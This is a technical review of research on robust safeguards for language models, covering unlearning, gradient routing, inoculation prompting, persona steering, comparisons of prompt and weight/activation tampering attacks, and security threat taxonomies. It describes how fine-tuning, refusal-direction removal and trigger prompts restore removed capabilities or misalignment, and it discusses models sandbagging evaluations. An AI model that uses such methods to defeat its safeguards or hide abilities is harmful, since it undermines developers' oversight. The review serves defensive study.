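A stricter data filter removes more dangerous text but also discards more useful data. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the model train on the dangerous text but controlled which weights it changed. In ordinary training, an example can change any of the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, so that text labelled as dangerous mainly updates a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

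This can work even when many dangerous examples have no label. Suppose a toy model's prediction on dangerous text is *r* + *f*, where *r* is an ordinary weight and *f* a reserved one. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. The labelled examples train only *f*, which rises to 1. The prediction is then already correct on unlabelled examples, so they produce no error and *r* stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Deleting *f* then removes the knowledge completely. If a filter had discarded the labelled examples instead, the first unlabelled one would have produced an error of 1 and started training *r*.

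They tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with forest stories as the material to remove. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, routing beat filtering, even after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When every forest story was labeled, filtering was the most robust, and routing did no better than RMU after correcting for the general damage routing did to the model.

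In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology. After deleting the reserved weights, they repaired the model briefly on ordinary text and then retrained it on two hazardous biology documents, which is a very weak attack. Its loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The gap remained when they left the 20 tokens out of the loss, so the method had removed more than the ability to predict those tokens.

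Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, blocks changes to the ordinary weights directly. It also switches off the reserved weights when the model trains on text known to be safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. In one test, a small model's training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish, the language the researchers wanted to remove. The model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about a million tokens.

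They then used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Recovering the original loss on biology articles took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU. It also took 350 steps after strict filtering, which discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, and 325 after filtering biology alone. Masking therefore matched strict filtering while keeping some knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, but it used about 5% more compute.

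Some of that resistance may come from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, the two relearning curves met in the later stages. They expect masking, like filtering, to fail against prompts that supply the missing information, but they didn't test this.

### Distillation after unlearning

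Reserving weights works only if the developer plans for it before training. For a model that already exists, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs.

Their reason comes from an experiment on whether training removes a capability or only suppresses it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. It was therefore impossible to tell from the outputs alone which model still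 had traces of Korean in its weights.

Distillation also slowed relearning when the teacher was a model that had been through ordinary unlearning, in some cases nearly to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

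The copy is intact at α = 0 and completely erased at α = β = 1. Increasing α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used 0.015% as much data as the original training. A company that already distils its models could use far more data.

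### How much retraining an attacker needs

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suggest in *DETER* that filtering can be much weaker than these experiments imply. They trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered out the most medical fifth of the data. Their own method, also called DETER, adds a step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded text after every 50 ordinary steps, which makes the model worse at medicine. The table shows how many tokens on the removed subject an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss, for Glarou and Jaggi's largest models and for Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models.

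| | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology in Wikipedia | Medicine in PubMed papers |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, added to filtering |
| Filtering | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| The paper's own method | 92 million | 2.09 million, added to filtering |

The two figures for filtering differ nearly a thousandfold, and the choice of target probably explains much of the difference. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had seen about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, and the attacker needed a similar amount of the same kind of text to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages but measured loss on PubMed. A little fine-tuning on research papers teaches a model their style and vocabulary, so the model could reach the target without learning much medicine.

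DETER's advantage also depends on how it is measured. Attackers needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning against DETER as against filtering alone, and DETER had little effect on general text. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), only doubled the fine-tuning needed. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of the length of the original training, the DETER model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered model. DETER clearly delays an attacker, but there is weaker evidence that it limits the capability the attacker eventually gains.

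### Inoculation prompting

Filtering does not help when the unwanted behaviour appears throughout data the developer needs. For example, code examples may teach both useful programming and poor security. Such examples can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it after training. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish learned to write in capitals but still answered new questions in English.

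The instruction probably works because it leaves the model less to learn. When a model gives the next training token a probability *P*, the error that drives the update is proportional to 1 − *P*. If a token of insecure code has a probability of 5%, the error is 0.95. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 90%, the error is only 0.10, and the smaller update is less likely to change the model's general behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction has to describe the behaviour, since a nearly identical one that didn't mention insecure code didn't work.

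On GPT-4.1, one general instruction to act as a malicious assistant almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues also tested the method on a backdoor, using 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Saying that the model misbehaves when given an unusual token made the trigger far less effective, even though the instruction didn't name the token. Instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less effective, so the defender still had to suspect a backdoor.

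Inoculation also depends on the model obeying the prompt that asks for bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that these prompts often failed to produce the behaviour before training, possibly because the model refused. If so, a model made robust to harmful prompts could be harder to inoculate.

### Bringing the behaviour back with a prompt

Tan and colleagues attacked their inoculated models with prompts and recovered the unwanted behaviour fairly easily. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on data containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when questions were formatted like those examples. With inoculation and no system prompt, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the inoculation prompt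 raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

An inoculation prompt can therefore act like a backdoor trigger planted by the developer. Other prompts also acted as triggers, including some that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt and some that gave the opposite instruction. The results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger.

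Diluting bad data has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of code. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations worked much better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same system prompt.

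Inoculation may be safer when the model trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation prompt made GPT-4.1 misbehave 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

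Later work supports the main finding but shows that its size varies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers out of 721 under harmless prompts, similar to the low rate in the original experiment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) varied the wording of the inoculation around an invented word, but every related prompt it tested still raised misalignment.

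A developer can't test every prompt, but activations may help choose which ones to try. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and that activation similarity predicts this better than text similarity. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt. This resembles adversarial training with a known trigger, but developers facing a real backdoor don't know the trigger.

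### Preventative steering

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Subtracting such a vector from a finished model's activations can weaken the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning then does not have to shift the model in that direction to fit the data.

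Suppose that fitting some flawed data requires a layer's output to shift by 2 along a trait's direction. If the training program adds a steering vector that supplies the full shift, no error remains in that direction and the weights don't change. Removing the vector after training then leaves a model without the trait. If the vector supplies only 1.5, the weights learn the other 0.5. If it supplies 3, they learn −1 to compensate, and the finished model has less of the trait than it started with. Too strong a vector could also disturb other behaviour that depends on the same direction.

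The toy example also suggests how to attack the finished model. Adding the vector back while the model runs recreates the training conditions, just as restoring an inoculation prompt does. Only someone with access to the activations could do this directly, but a prompt that shifts them in the same direction might have a similar effect.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares preventative steering and inoculation prompting under matched training settings, which makes the comparison fairer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines how steering affects refusals. It reports that Chen and Arditi favoured preventative steering in 2025 because it preserves a model's abilities, but didn't evaluate refusals, and that nobody else had studied the effect directly. The paper tests three models on three safety benchmarks, at steering strengths where the trait is weaker and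 both MMLU scores and coherence look normal. A developer who checked only those measures would miss any change in how readily the model refuses.

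## Whether the same models fail under every kind of attack

Most of the experiments so far compare a hardened model with its undefended original. Another approach is to run the same attacks on many models and see whether the models that fail under one attack also fail under the others. Che and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology.

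### Eleven attacks on eight unlearning methods

The researchers used eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions, or checkpoints, at even intervals during each method's training. A TAR model released by its developers brought the total to 65. The eight methods were TAR, RMU, RMU with LAT, representation rerouting, RepNoise, GradDiff, ELM and PB&J. GradDiff raises the model's error on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text. ELM trains the model to write about a hazardous subject like someone who knows nothing about it. PB&J removes activation directions that matter a great deal for hazardous answers but little for others.

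Five of the eleven attacks changed only the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, another automated search called BEAST, and a handwritten prompt. None of the unlearning methods had trained against these five, so they represented prompts a developer hasn't foreseen. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered activations, one at the embeddings and one at an inner layer. Four altered weights, through pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one that updated all the weights and one that trained only a small set of added ones.

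Each attack had to use the same change for every question, because an attack tailored to one question could raise the model's score by pushing it towards the correct letter, without showing that it knew anything. The measure of success was the rise in the model's WMDP-Bio score.

The table shows the checkpoint from each method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
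|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Compared with the original model, representation rerouting lowered the score after the best input attack by 47 percentage points, but lowered the score after tampering by only 5. ELM lowered the score after the best input attack by 37 points and did not lower the score after tampering. So unlearning gave substantial protection against these input attacks but very little against tampering.

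The methods also ranked differently against prompts than against tampering. Among the six that left the model fluent, rerouting held up best against prompts, while RMU held up best against tampering, even though prompts recovered more from RMU than from most of the others.

GradDiff was about as incoherent as TAR, yet its score rose to 67%. Damaging a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will resist tampering, perhaps because fine-tuning can repair the damage and restore the knowledge at the same time.

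### What the principal components measure

Che and colleagues arranged the results in a grid with one row per model and one column per attack. They then applied principal component analysis, which can show whether a few underlying quantities account for most of the differences between rows. The invented grid below shows how the method works. Each entry is a gain in percentage points.

| Model | Prompt attack | Embedding attack | Fine-tuning |
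|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 36 |
| Average | 5 | 10 | 34 |

The analysis starts by subtracting each column's average. The squares of what remains add up to 20 for the prompt column, 80 for embedding and 16 for fine-tuning, or 116 overall. The embedding gain is always twice the prompt gain, so a single number for each model describes both columns. That number, the first principal component, explains 100 of the 116, or 86% of the variation. The fine-tuning column is the second component and explains the other 14%.

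Two components thus describe the three attacks completely, but the prompt results don't help predict the fine-tuning results. Fine-tuning raises the scores of models 1 and 4 equally, although prompts work four times as well on model 4. Fine-tuning is by far the most damaging attack here, but it accounts for the smallest share of the variation because the analysis counts only differences between models. If it had raised every score by exactly 34 points, it would have accounted for none of the variation.

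In the real grid, three components explained 89% of the variation across eleven attacks. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That seems right for the input attacks, whose success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with one another and with the input attacks. The first component mostly separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other nine attacks, so the fact that a few components explain most of the variation doesn't mean that all eleven attacks exploit the same weakness.

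The 89% is also less striking than it sounds. If eleven unrelated attacks all varied equally, three components would explain about 40% of the variation among 65 models by chance alone. The real attacks varied unequally, with the best tampering gains in the table of methods ranging from 8 to 47 points and the best input gains from 1 to 14. Che and colleagues did not rescale the columns to correct for this, so a few attacks with large swings could account for much of the total variation.

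### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Among the tampering methods tested, embedding attacks, inner-layer attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning gave the results that could best substitute for prompt attack results.

Fine-tuning on biology papers predicted the models' ranking less well. However, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. An evaluator could therefore use the better fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

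A stricter test used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, although pruning and harmless fine-tuning still had some predictive value. Tampering gains on WMDP-Bio also did little to predict how the models performed on the institute's own test of biology capabilities. The approach may help predict the effects of a new attack on a familiar task, but it is much less useful for a new task.

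Che and colleagues' last and most practical test was whether an evaluator who can run only a few attacks could predict how much the most successful input attack would recover. They fitted linear regressions, each time leaving out every model from one unlearning method and predicting the results for those models. With four attacks as predictors, the best set of input attacks scored 0.77, and the best set that could also include tampering attacks scored 0.83. These figures are correlations according to the paper's text, but R², the share of variation explained, according to a caption. If the caption is right, the correlations would be about 0.88 and 0.91.

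Part of the improvement from adding tampering attacks comes from having more sets of predictors to choose from. With one input attack held out, there are five ways to pick four of the remaining input attacks, but 330 ways to pick four once the six tampering attacks are available. The 330 include the original five, so the best score could not fall. In a similar test with three predictors, the five most accurate sets all contained a tampering attack, but so do about nine in ten of all possible sets.

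Che and colleagues argue that their test may understate the value of tampering. The two most effective input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in similar ways, so results from one predict results from the other well. A new prompt attack might resemble neither, and tampering results could then help more. But adding tampering results brought no consistent benefit for predicting the average input attack instead of the worst one.

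### Why 65 models are not 65 independent tests

All 65 models started from the same Llama model, and most belong to series of eight, each from a single training run. Che and colleagues say in a footnote that the points are not independent and that readers shouldn't treat the reported *p* values as formal tests.

The checkpoints can also create a correlation even if the attacks have nothing in common. Suppose prompts always recover a tenth of the knowledge a model has lost, and fine-tuning recovers eight tenths. An early checkpoint that has lost 10 points gains 1 from prompts and 8 from fine-tuning. A later checkpoint that has lost 40 points gains 4 from prompts and 32 from fine-tuning. The two gains are perfectly correlated because the later checkpoint has more to recover. The researchers gave more weight to models that had unlearned well, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

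A rough way around the problem is to take only one model per method. Across the eight unlearned models in the table, the correlation between the best input gain and the best tampering gain is about 0.41. It falls to about −0.62 without ELM, which had the largest gain under both kinds of attack, and the barely fluent TAR model, which gained little under either. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but the change of sign shows that eight can't settle much either. The best tampering attack is also a different measure from pruning or harmless fine-tuning, which were better predictors.

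Transfer has to be tested directly, because even a strong correlation across independent models would not establish it. Kuo and colleagues ran such a test and found that ART gave no protection against fine-tuning.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its defence against fine-tuning, PATCHER, also protected against jailbreak prompts. PATCHER trains a model against stronger simulated fine-tuning attacks than earlier defences used. The paper suggests that this makes the model less sensitive to shifts in its embeddings. TAR also simulates fine-tuning, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that it made their model easier to jailbreak. The effect on prompts evidently depends on how a defence trains the model, which a correlation across finished models can't show.

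### Nine models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals instead of biology knowledge. They tested nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the original, the circuit-breaker model, the LAT model and a TAR model trained to refuse. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything. They measured how much harmful compliance rose after each attack.

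Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which already complied with most requests, so the attacks could add little. There was no clear correlation between how well tampering and prompt attacks worked on each model. But with nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

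Three principal components explained 96% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than the 89% for unlearning. Nine points can differ from their average along at most eight independent directions, however many attacks there are, so three components would typically explain about 70% even if the attacks were unrelated and varied equally. One unusual model can also produce a component of its own, and the uncensored model was unusual by design.

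The researchers also tested Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering were generally more vulnerable to Cascade. But tampering did not usually do more damage than Cascade, so here the damage from fine-tuning was not a reliably high estimate of the damage prompts could do.

Attacks on refusal may still share mechanisms. Like the experiments behind ReFAT, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that different jailbreaks all weakened the model's activation along the refusal direction. The six jailbreaks it tested did so by up to 83%. If most jailbreaks work partly by suppressing the same signal, a few components could describe their success. The paper recommends building models that rely on several independent signals, which would not fit this pattern.

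### Evidence from other models

No later study seems to have run Che and colleagues' full set of attacks on many models from different families. In the closest study, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to the same Llama model. They attacked each resulting model with an improved version of GCG, relearning on hazardous biology, and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

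Fan and colleagues' findings partly contradict those of Che and colleagues. Fan and colleagues found that a method's resistance to prompt attacks tracked its resistance to relearning more closely than its resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' data, harmless fine-tuning behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, while fine-tuning on biology papers behaved differently. The studies used different models and different harmless data (encyclopaedia text in one, maths problems and sentence classification in the other), so it's hard to say which pattern would hold more widely. Fan and colleagues suggest that resistance to prompt attacks and resistance to relearning are related because both attacks use material on the forgotten subject to look for the worst case.

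Fan and colleagues also compared some methods with and without an added defence, which is closer to a test of transfer. One such defence trains the model under small damaging changes to its weights, as adversarial weight perturbation does for image classifiers. The added defences generally helped against relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks, though adding LAT to RMU did not consistently help. Some of the benefit may again come from damage to the model. Several of these methods left models that answered biology questions with repeated fragments of text, and Fan and colleagues think this may be why jailbreaks recovered so little from them.

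They then repeated one comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to treat the hazardous text as a response to avoid. The table gives WMDP scores.

| Attack | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of sentences | 70% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on film reviews | 53% | 36% |
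| Relearning on hazardous biology | 69% | 79% |

RMU held up much better than NPO against unrelated fine-tuning and somewhat worse against relearning. All of these attacks change the weights, so even "robust to weight attacks" is too broad a label for either model. NPO had also left the model unable to solve any problems in a standard maths test, whereas the RMU model solved 90%. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks may have repaired NPO's general damage and restored the biology knowledge in the process.

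Studies of other models mostly confirm that tampering succeeds, but don't show whether the same models fail under every attack. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B and reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.93 and 0.86, slightly above those of the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three more models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning remained weak against prompts and refusal-direction removal. In TamperBench, the worst-case scores of undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were all between 0.86 and 0.90. When every model fails to nearly the same extent, scores vary too little for a correlation between attacks to be informative.

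The results of prompt attacks seem far less uniform on other models than in Che and colleagues' experiment. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 jailbreaks on ten models and found that success varied enormously between attacks, even on the newer and stronger models. It warns that a single robustness score can hide severe weaknesses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the strongest attack differed between recent Claude models. A single persuasive prompt, with no further search, succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. The five input attacks on unlearned models may have given such similar results because each was one fixed prompt for the same multiple-choice test.

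Models with a shared origin can have different weaknesses, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports. But in the same study, deleting the refusal direction at the same place in twelve models at least doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in ten of them. One activation attack can therefore work on most models in a group even though different prompts defeat each one.

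### Tampering as a test for closed models

Anyone who releases a model's weights has reason to test it against tampering. Che and colleagues argue that a company should also do this when its customers can only send prompts. A search for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on the danger, because it may miss a worse one. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no evaluator can try them all. Engineers allow for unknown stresses by testing a structure well beyond its expected load, and tampering could serve as a similar test for a language model.

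Fine-tuning attacks also take little compute. They used at most 16 training steps according to the paper's main text, or up to 50 according to its appendix, while a GCG search ran the model thousands of times.

Casper (2025), a coauthor of the paper, goes further in his talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*. He proposes that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy. He reasons that fine-tuning has drawn out harmful capabilities, even those behind unknown triggers, at least as well as any other method.

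This would be especially useful if a model hid its abilities during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found that editing activations could recover hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did, though not from a model with circuit breakers. But the models in such experiments are artificial, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that abilities may be easier to recover from a model trained to underperform until it sees a password than from one that underperforms because of goals it has developed.

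A company with a closed model could object that tampering tests exaggerate the model's risk. After tampering, all six fluent unlearned models scored between 57% and 71%. A rule based on those scores would reject all of them, including the rerouted model, even though the best prompt recovered only two points from it. Fine-tuning on biology papers may also teach a model things that no prompt could have drawn out.

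Supporters of tampering tests can reply that a cautious test should err toward false alarms. If a model withstands tampering, the company has some reason to expect that it will withstand new prompts. If it doesn't, the capability is probably still there, and the company has to rely on prompt tests and other safeguards to judge whether customers could reach it. Tampering could also become possible later if the weights leak or the company offers fine-tuning. False alarms are probably acceptable for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for milder harms it is harder to justify rejecting a useful model because of an attack its users can't carry out.

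Fine-tuning can also underestimate what prompts can do, which is the more serious problem. The UK institute's attack beat fine-tuning on five of the 65 models, and Cascade often matched or beat it on the nine refusal models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are an even clearer example, because a brief fine-tuning attack would have missed what anyone could get from them by putting the right document in the prompt.

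## What a threat taxonomy covering all four surfaces would need

Security teams use threat taxonomies, which classify attacks, to decide what to test. The main ones cover prompts and poisoned data well, but cover changed weights less and changed activations hardly at all. They also rarely indicate how far a defence against one category helps against another. Without that information, a developer who has classed O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as robust to weight attacks has no particular reason to test them with a biology paper in the prompt.

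### NIST's taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, last updated in March 2025, separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists four attacker goals: making the system unavailable, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information and enabling misuse. The four capabilities are control of training data, query access, control of documents the model will read, and control of the model's parameters.

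These capabilities nearly match the attack surfaces. Query access and control of documents both allow input attacks, and the other two allow poisoning and weight attacks. None of them covers changing activations while the model runs. The taxonomy has a category for "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, but it describes only what they know.

The taxonomy includes two forms of weight tampering. In model poisoning, an attacker distributes a tampered model for others to use. In fine-tuning circumvention, the attacker trains away a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning circumvention appears in the taxonomy's diagram and its description of model control, but not in the index of attack classes, where the only entry under misuse is prompt injection. A team that used the index as a checklist for misuse would therefore test prompts but not fine-tuning.

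The predictive half also separates poisoners who can choose the labels of their examples from those who can't, a useful distinction that the generative half lacks. This was an important difference between Manoj and Blum's backdoor experiments and those of Weng and colleagues. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether the attacker writes the answers in the training examples or only the prompts.

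Vassilev and colleagues mostly list defences under the attacks they address, but sometimes explain where a defence's protection ends. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record. They explain that it protects against attackers who try to reconstruct records, but gives no guarantee against those who try to copy the model, because it protects the data, not the model. A taxonomy of all four surfaces would need similar statements about where the protection of circuit breakers or TAR ends. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend testing every new defence against unforeseen attacks, but don't specify that some of these should be on another surface.

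### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, groups attack techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and a project, focused partly on AI agents, that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

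A single ATLAS tactic can include attacks on several surfaces, because attacks on different surfaces can serve the same purpose. The matrix has no column for what the attacker changes, so a reader looking for weight or activation attacks has to go through the individual techniques. ATLAS also links defences to techniques, which helps a security team choose defences to consider. But the links don't include attack success rates with and without the defence, so a defence linked to two techniques hasn't necessarily been effective against both.

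MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduce a field that would be worth copying. It records the level of evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter the matrix by this field to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, publishes a ranked list of risks for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) released the newest edition in August. According to SC Media, the ten risks are, in order:

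1. prompt injection
2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or autonomy than it needs
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. misinformation
8. exposure of hidden context, such as the developer's instructions
9. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings
10. improper handling of the model's output

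Some of these are attacks, while others are design faults or bad outcomes. Weight tampering comes under two headings. Supply chain risks include tampered models and adapters (small sets of added weights). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), data and model poisoning now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. The previous version of that entry, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covered poisoned fine-tuning data and backdoors in shared models but did not discuss users who deliberately train away a model's refusals.

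The ninth category concerns document embeddings, not the model's activations. Many applications store a vector for each document so that they can search for passages to put in the prompt. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes attacks that exploit these vectors, for example to infer what is in another customer's documents. Tampering with the search can change which text the model reads, which makes it an input attack on the model.

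The list is written from the viewpoint of someone protecting an application from outsiders, but a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals isn't attacking an application. OWASP's main advice, which Invicti quotes, is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. That advice makes sense for a bank's chatbot, but people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the surrounding system.

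The ranking shows why undefended baselines matter. OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to a collection of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP argues that few successful attacks reach the public record because organisations defend heavily against prompt injection. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that few people tried it. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing how often the same attacks succeed against undefended systems.

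The 2026 edition also maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Such a mapping helps teams translate between vocabularies, but it can't show that a defence against one attack works against another, because attacks under the same heading can need different defences.

A separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, comes closer to sorting by surface. *2. Input threats* covers attacks through the inputs of a deployed system, and *3. Development-time threats* covers the environment in which developers prepare data and build models. The page on input threats starts with controls that apply to the whole group, which is a claim about how widely a defence works, but only among input threats.

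Academic frameworks have tended to unify one part of the field at a time. Vassilev and colleagues cite a framework by Suciu and colleagues for attackers with partial knowledge of a system, and one by Salem and colleagues that relates different ways of inferring facts about training data. Che and colleagues group activation and weight attacks as "model tampering", and Shankar and colleagues relate the depth of unlearning to the attacker's access. None of these frameworks covers all four surfaces, but a broader taxonomy could borrow from each.

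### Attacks that fit more than one surface

Several important attacks don't fit under a single surface, so sorting by surface alone, though simpler, isn't enough. NIST's taxonomy classes attacks made through a fine-tuning service as control of the model, while OWASP's treatment of fine-tuning suggests classing them as poisoning. The choice affects whether a team thinks first of building safeguards into the weights or of screening the data, although the company running the service can do both.

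Refusal-direction removal can be an activation attack or a weight attack. If a benchmark listed the two versions separately, a defence that stopped the removal would get credit on two surfaces for stopping essentially one attack. The versions still differ in their consequences, because only the weight attack produces an edited model that can be passed on to people who don't know how to make the edit.

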